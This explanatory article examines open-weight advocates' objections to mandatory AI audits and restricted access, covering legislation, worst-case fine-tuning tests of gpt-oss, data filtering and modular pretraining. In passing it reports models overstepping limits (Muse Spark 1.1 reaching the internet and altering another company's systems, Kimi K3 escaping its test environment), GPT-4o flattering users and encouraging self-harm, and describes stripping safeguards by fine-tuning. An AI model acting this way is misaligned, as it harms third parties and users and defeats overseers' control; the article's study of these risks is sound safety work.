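# Open-weight advocates' objections to mandatory audits and restricted access for frontier AI

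## Open weights, audits and the rules that apply to them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model outputs. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose weights are not published, by four to seven months in cyber capability.

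Some governments, researchers and AI companies want developers to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, or those close to them) or submit them to an outside audit before release. Some also want developers to offer these models only to approved users at first. Many people who favour publishing weights object that such rules cannot fit a model anyone can change, that openness already serves the purpose of an audit, that mandates entrench large companies and officials, and that limits on access weaken the people who defend computer systems. Some of these critics reject any mandate, while others accept testing above a certain level of capability.

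Much of the dispute is about rules that no legislature has put into force. None of the main measures in the European Union, California, New York or Washington requires developers to get permission before publishing weights, and the best-known American bill to require yearly outside audits was vetoed in 2024.

### Weights, code and data

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists three components of a model: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and running the training. Developers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish none of these, and users send requests to a service the developer controls. An open-weight developer publishes the weights and keeps the rest private. Open-source AI, as the Initiative defines it, comes with the weights, the training code, and either the training data or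 a detailed account of how the developer built it.

A hospital or bank that has a model's weights can run the model on its own hardware or pay a hosting company of its choice to run it. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data to change its behaviour. The modified copy is called a derivative model. Anyone with the weights also has what auditors call white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Outsiders studying a closed model usually have black-box access, which is limited to the outputs, unless the developer grants them more.

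A model's weights are not enough to work out where a behaviour came from, though. The Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers put new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. Outsiders could not have done this with the weights alone, because the experiment needed the full dataset and the intermediate versions Ai2 had saved during training. So when advocates argue that the public can inspect an open model, it matters whether they mean one released with only its weights or also with its training data and intermediate versions.

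### Why a release cannot be recalled

The developer of a closed model runs it on machines it controls, so it can monitor requests for misuse, block accounts, and add filters or withdraw the model at short notice. These controls can fail, and thieves can steal the weights, but while the developer holds the only copy, it can change the model for every user.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy and needs nothing further from the developer. Deleting the original file or publishing a safer version does not affect copies already downloaded. Users can often remove a model's safeguards easily, as Hedlin points out, and then share the altered version. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can then work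 only at particular chokepoints. Hardware is a plausible chokepoint because some open-weight models need specialised machines, though others run on a personal device.

Nobody can revoke or update a model's weights after release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats this as grounds for caution, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Companies campaigning for open weights accept it but draw a different conclusion. Because the weights cannot be recalled, a check on the developer has to come before publication if it is to stop anything.

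### Testing, audits, licences and restricted access

People in this debate slide between four demands, and an objection that defeats one of them may leave another untouched.

Testing is the least restrictive of these requirements, because a law could require tests and still leave the developer free to publish the model whatever the results. An evaluation measures what a model can or will do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network, and either the developer or a government laboratory can run it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before deployment under arrangements that remain voluntary.

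In an audit, an outside party checks a model or its developer against stated criteria. The auditor may examine the model, and may also examine whether the company's security is adequate and whether its staff followed their written procedures. The distinction matters when the weights are open, because changes others make after release can put an audit of the model out of date but don't alter what the company did beforehand. Either kind of audit may depend on mandated access, a legal duty to let the auditor or a government see the model, its internals or the company's records.

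Licensing makes it unlawful to release a model without prior approval from an authority. This moves the decision from the developer to an official, so advocates of openness oppose licensing more strongly than any other demand, and defenders of milder rules keep insisting that they are not proposing it.

Restricted access limits who may use a model, for a time or indefinitely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports, for example, that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. A company can restrict a closed model this way by changing who gets an account, but it has no equivalent control over published weights. A developer could send the weights to a few chosen recipients, but each would hold a full copy and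 could pass it on. For an open-weight developer, a temporary restriction therefore delays publication in practice, and an indefinite one prohibits it.

### California's first attempt

Open-source groups fought their largest battle over these ideas in 2024, over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, the developer had to secure it against theft, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on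 critical infrastructure. From 1 January 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. (An earlier committee analysis by the California State Assembly had the audits starting in 2028.)

The bill combined testing with an audit of the company. The developer would judge the risk itself before release, and the Attorney General could sue, so the bill was not a licensing scheme. The auditor would check the company's compliance with the bill's requirements, and the Attorney General could request the unredacted report.

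California's SB 1047 had no exemption for open weights, and its shutdown duty drew the sharpest attack. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies, objected that developers would have to halt a model and all its derivatives, which nobody can do after third parties have downloaded it. That was a fair complaint about the duty as the statement described it, but the text that passed is narrower. It defines a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model, the models "controlled by a developer", and the derivatives the developer controls, so it excludes copies that other people run on their own machines. The Alliance was evidently describing a different draft, because its statement also refers to a "similar performance" test for coverage that the final definition lacks.

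Other duties did extend beyond the developer's own copies. The developer would have had to take reasonable care in its testing procedure to assess whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and to address the possibility that someone could modify the model, or use it to build another, in a way that enabled critical harm. An open-weight developer would have had to do this before release, even though it would never see many of the copies involved.

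Two provisions limited developers' responsibility. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the responsible developer of the result. The second provision excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It is an early legal version of marginal risk, the idea that one should judge a release by the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

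The bill's opponents differed in how strongly they objected. Firefox maker Mozilla, the non-profit research group EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, wrote to Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development and wanted the bill improved so that it would not harm the open-source community (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to weigh the serious harm it might do to the open-source ecosystem and to pursue alternatives. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* was more critical. It granted that the bill banned no existing open model but called the bill a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. These warnings were all predictions, since by the AI Alliance's own account no openly available model had yet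 reached 10^26 operations.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected to regulating models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out equally dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention open source, although people sometimes remember the veto as a win for the open-source argument and the lobbying may well have influenced it. It also raises no objection to audits, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols.

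### The European exemption and where it stops

The European Union's AI Act includes an exemption for open-source models. According to Levi and colleagues, the Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties. Article 53, as adopted in 2024, lifts two of those duties from providers that publish a model's weights, together with information on its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. These providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

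The Act defines open source more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does. It requires neither the training code nor the data, so many models that the Initiative would class as open-weight can qualify. The licence matters more, since it must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, so a company that publishes weights but forbids commercial use does not get the exemption.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, which are the ones this dispute is mostly about. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 1047. Article 55 requires providers of these models, whether or not the weights are open, to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Providers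 must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Those duties require testing, but no official has to approve the release. Separately, Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the access needed for the evaluation. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further, calling for signatories with systemic-risk models to bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

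The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. On the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 93 also allows the Commission to call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the Act's strongest remedy, but it is also the one least likely to work for open weights. The provider of a closed model can turn off the service, while an open-weight provider can do little more than take down its own download page.

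### The two state laws that passed

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped nearly everything contentious, including the shutdown duty and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to do so. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

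Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish how they handle safety and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them.

Neither law exempts open weights, and neither seems to need to. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model, and it can do this regardless of what other people do with the copies. The revenue test protects small laboratories from the heavier duties, whether or not they publish their weights. American states do not now force audits on open-source developers, and people who say they do are describing SB 1047, which never became law.

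### The federal order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models.

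The order does not mention open weights. It assumes that a developer can widen access in steps, first to the government, then to the partners, and later to the public. An open-weight developer could easily take part in the first step, since the weights are still private then. The partner stage is more awkward for the reason given above. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

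Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two closed Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public access. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction of the order and argues that, together with the GPT-5.6 episode, it amounts to de facto licensing. The practical argument is strong, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its product will hesitate to refuse a voluntary review. The legal contradiction is less clear. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and does not promise that the government will avoid using other tools, while section 5 leaves the existing powers of federal departments intact.

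The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It has not published the document, which has caused a separate dispute, so all that is known about the framework's coverage comes from people who attended briefings or spoke to those who did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define "state of the art". It excludes open models, and a further clause rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. Three people familiar with the policy gave a matching account to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

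Accounts differ on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as applying to open-weight models made by US companies. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would not face testing either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) may reconcile the two. The framework is voluntary, and a lobbyist told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, an advanced open-weight model from Moonshot. On that reading, officials had no way to reach Chinese models through the framework, rather than choosing to exempt them. The administration had separately considered trade restrictions and an official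 warning against using Chinese models. On any of the three accounts, nobody tests Chinese open-weight models under the framework.

The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Not every exempt company welcomed its position. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that firms working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and that some feared customers would move to closed products that appeared to have government approval.

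| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Testing or audit | Approval before release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Testing procedure; yearly outside audit | No, but a bar on unreasonably risky releases | No exemption; shutdown limited to copies the developer controls |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluation of systemic-risk models; Commission may demand access | No | Partial exemption, not for systemic-risk models |
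| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published reports; no audit duty | No | No exemption |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety framework; no audit duty | No | No exemption |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Disclaimed | No mention |
| August framework (US) | Final but unpublished | Voluntary review | No formal requirement | Reportedly outside it |

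### The letter of 24 July 2026

Eleven days before the White House briefed companies on that exemption, a group of technology firms published a letter defending open models. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the 25 original signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and two bodies from the older open-source movement, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 names by 2 August, and Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) has around 270, including Amazon. EleutherAI has also signed, so all three groups that wrote the 2024 letter to Wiener now support this one.

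Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they can offer. These incentives are relevant to both the signatories and their critics, but they don't show who is right, and OpenAI's signature does not fit the pattern very well.

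The signatories want policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to fund shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They ask for targeted legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, rather than broad limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They also ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad.

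The letter's signatories do not say what would make a restriction premature, or when it would stop being premature. They also do not mention audits, licensing or a duty to test before release. They do not reject all testing, since they list "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) among the things openness makes possible. Google and OpenAI, which had signed the letter, also had representatives at the August meeting on voluntary government review and evidently saw no conflict.

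The signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suggests some disagreement with testing before release, since its purpose is to find a danger before it has harmed anyone. A strict reading of the phrase could count against any mandate, while a looser one could accept that a model has sufficiently demonstrated harm if it helps a tester build a weapon. The roughly 270 signatory organisations probably include some that hold each view.

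Other groups have since supported open weights with different aims. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Open Source Initiative welcomed the companies' campaign but also wants developers to publish code and data information.

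The July signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and altered copies are hard to track down or undo. They argued that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They did not address what an auditor could usefully establish about a model before others begin to modify it.

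## Can an audit cover a model that anyone can change?

An audit covers the version of a model that the auditor examined. With open weights, the version that does harm may be an altered one that no auditor saw and that the developer cannot monitor, update or shut down. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes this as a common argument against safety controls for open models, and rejects it. In MacCarthy's summary, the argument is that the tested model may be reasonably safe with its guardrails in place, but bad actors will use a version without them.

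These premises are mostly true, and they support the conclusion that an audit of an open-weight model has to measure what the model could do after an attacker has modified it. They give much weaker support to the conclusion that auditing such a model is pointless.

### Which parts of the argument hold

The point about monitoring and updating is correct. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users can also turn off any filter that is separate from an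 open model. An open-weight developer therefore could not comply with a law that required it to monitor its users or patch every copy, but it could comply with a duty to test the model before release.

The premise that people can alter open-weight models is also correct. They can cheaply remove the safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models altered for this purpose. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so altered versions are already causing harm.

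The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can alter a model once and share the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it. They think the barrier is higher for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune.

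The argument's weakest step is the assumption that the harmful version will be an altered one. MacCarthy gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, it reached the internet through a testing company's configuration error and changed another company's internal systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the same tests. Researchers also reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Neither incident required anyone to remove a safeguard. Most businesses that download a model presumably want it to behave as the developer intended, so an audit of the published version is directly relevant to them.

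### Are removable safeguards worth auditing?

MacCarthy's main reply is that developers shouldn't leave out safety features just because people can remove them. That seems right for the many users who will never try to remove them, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about audits. Safeguards can be worth having even if a certificate that they work gives a regulator very little information about what a determined attacker could do, and determined attackers are the main reason people want audits of frontier models.

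MacCarthy also argues that closed models have the same problem, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers without giving them the weights. Tse and colleagues note that such services can override a hosted model's guardrails, and Casper and colleagues cite several tampering studies that used them. An auditor who examines only the standard version of such a model misses part of what customers can do with it.

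The problem is smaller for closed models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that a company hosting the fine-tuning can monitor use, keep its guardrails running and revoke a customer's access. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind and also publishes open weights, so it has a commercial interest in both. MacCarthy's other example, distillation, is weaker because it produces a separate model that imitates the closed one and leaves the original unchanged.

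Anthropic accepts that guardrails are very hard to apply to open weights but still wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It argued in its July 2026 statement that testing should settle whether open models carry more risk. Open-weight developers may discount this view because Anthropic sells closed models, but it is harder for them to discount Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI produced with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, recommends treating tests under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release.

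### Testing the worst version an attacker could make

A worst-case evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. The tester acts as an attacker would, removing the model's refusals, training it further in a dangerous field and giving it useful tools, and then measures what it can do. If this version cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, versions made by people with less money and skill probably cannot either. A single test can therefore cover many derivative models that nobody has made yet.

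An audit that tests only the published version largely measures whether the model will refuse harmful requests, which an attacker can change. Auditors can instead run a worst-case test to measure the abilities an attacker could draw out of the weights. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave after tampering, and that auditors need full access to the weights to do better.

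An audit's result depends on what kind of attacker the tester assumes. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this vague, so their findings can't be compared. Zhang wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. A model might be useless to an amateur with a month but very useful to a funded laboratory with two years, so "safe in the worst case" has no definite meaning unless the tester specifies the attacker.

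Even a carefully specified test can miss things. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Attackers may also find better training methods and tools after the model's release. An auditor can then repeat the test, but nobody can withdraw the model if it fails. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, under which an open-weight model would count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

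*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for assessing open weights, though it says that such testing is uncommon and that it is unclear how to do it rigorously. The second conclusion is sound in principle, but a legislature that wrote it into law today would be relying on an immature method.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

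OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt. Before releasing two open-weight models named gpt-oss in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

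They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without damaging its abilities. They then made a biology version, trained on expert material and on using a web browser, and a cybersecurity version, trained on 264 hacking-competition puzzles. The company wanted to know whether either version would reach the "High" level in its internal risk policy. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

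OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither did. OpenAI had already placed o3, one of its closed models, below High. On the company's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point above o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio's wider assessment, which included testing by hand, put it below o3 in reliability and depth.

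The cybersecurity training had very little effect. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which extra hacking practice did not fix. These cybersecurity results are now out of date. According to Thinking Machines, by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. An open-weight model with those abilities would presumably perform very differently on the same test.

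OpenAI also asked how much danger gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. It compared the model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese companies. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one rival came close. The researchers had not fine-tuned the rivals or given them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the finding that its release added little risk. However, the study did not establish how dangerous the rivals could become.

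Another weakness of a standard based on comparison is that its baseline can change. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this objection to OpenAI's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing and raised the baseline before gpt-oss was released. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could push open models to high-risk levels with no single clear jump, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

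### How independent was the review?

Özcan and colleagues also say that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight, which is only partly fair. OpenAI gave an early draft and unpublished details of the method to SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session with them. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training material on laboratory procedures and a new test that the model could not have seen.

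OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from reviewers. They wanted it to use a stronger method of drawing out the model's abilities in all the tests, drop one imperfect laboratory test from its risk thresholds, and run an extra comparison that accounted for closed models' refusals. OpenAI explained each decision, and its reasons are not obviously bad. But the company chose the reviewers, set the threshold and decided what to do with their advice. In a mandatory audit, someone else would have made at least some of those choices.

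The arrangement may still be a useful template for auditors. A worst-case test is only as good as the attack it uses, and an outside auditor will rarely have training tools as good as the developer's. If the developer does the hostile training while outsiders check the method and test the result, the audit benefits from those tools. The auditors then have to guard against the developer making a weak attempt.

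Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release. OpenAI had assumed that people would make such versions, so their existence does not show that its testing failed. To overturn the conclusion of that testing, someone would need to produce a version substantially more dangerous than the one OpenAI built. Wallace and colleagues concede that this is possible, since their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

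### What developers have done since

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run private tests, but outsiders cannot tell.

Thinking Machines has done more, giving four outside organisations early access to its Inkling models before publishing them in 2026. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them for weapons and cyber risks. It found that these versions provided no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

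This was a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals but not training the model to be better at biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's work. Its post also gives conclusions without scores. The company acknowledges that Inkling is not among the most capable models and that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, as Tse and colleagues describe. That order leaves time for worst-case testing but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

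### Filtering the training data

A worst-case test would be more reassuring if the weights held less for an attacker to recover. Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. EleutherAI argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that this suppression is plausibly effective only when people use a model through an interface the developer monitors. EleutherAI signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, so this criticism comes from within the open-source movement.

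The post accompanied a study of the alternative, removing the dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a large body of training text for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter version of their filter discarded every document with at least two of those terms, around 8 per cent of the main collection. In the other version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

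The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the hazardous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. More importantly for audits, further training did not easily restore the missing knowledge, even when the researchers used up to 10,000 training steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Earlier protections, which developers add after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

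How much this proves depends on the attacker. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. In their later paper, Casper and colleagues are more cautious and accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The attacks in the study took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent, while OpenAI's imagined attacker had a budget in the millions. The comparison is rough, because the filtered models were small and so cheap to train, but the study doesn't show that filtering would stop that attacker.

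Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered ones. A different safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model adds little here, since a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. This argument is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a model that can combine many. The study tested factual knowledge with harmless stand-in questions, so it could not measure the effect of combining facts.

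OpenAI's results with filtering were discouraging. It roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues probably got a different result because they tried to remove the topic entirely, while halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider research that filtering can work for whole fields of science but does not work well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, which matters because the American executive order of June 2026 concentrates on cyber capabilities.

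### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A developer that uses filtering but also wants a fully capable model for trusted users has to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The work is a collaboration between the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, which described it as promising in its July statement on open weights.

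Their method adds several small modules to each layer of a model and assigns each module a subject, such as virology. When the model trains on a virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core does so only some of the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module. Deleting the module after training leaves a model close to one that never saw the virology texts. The developer can keep the complete version for approved users and, as Roland and colleagues suggest, delete the dangerous modules before an open release.

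They tested this on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model on a subject by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance, so a score of 0.6 means the model did as well as the ordinary model after 60 per cent of its training. In a first experiment with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one of the topics it was meant to be without, it scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. These last two scores are well above zero because much of what a model learns about any topic is general language. In the larger experiments, the gap between scores on kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew.

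The method produced five different combinations of abilities from a single training run, with a fifth of the compute needed to filter the data and train five times. It also coped better with imperfect labels. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, while the filtered models scored 0.85. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this may be the more important advantage. A developer that intends to publish only one version gains little from the saved compute, since it could filter the data once.

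Roland and colleagues offer less evidence on resistance to attack than the filtering study does. They tried to restore the missing abilities with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of what was lost. They have not tested the method at the scale of frontier models, and they do not know how it interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also say it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

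With either technique, an auditor would still need a worst-case test to check that the dangerous knowledge is really missing and to measure how much effort it takes to restore. If restoring it takes nearly as much effort as training a new model, the audit of the original will remain informative about most of its derivatives. No one has yet shown that restoring it is this hard for a frontier model.

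### Who should answer for a derivative model?

A company could take a published model and spend far more on further training than the auditor assumed in a worst-case test, producing a model the audit didn't cover. At some point, responsibility then has to move from the original developer to the company that changed the model.

OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a seven-figure budget, would have spent less than SB 1047's $10 million threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what such an attacker could do. That is close to what OpenAI's tests tried to establish. A high threshold suits worst-case testing because it makes the developer answerable for changes it could have simulated before release. Open-source developers can fairly reply that it also makes them answerable for strangers acting against their wishes. The weight of that burden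 depends on whether the law requires reasonable care before publication or imposes liability for whatever happens later.

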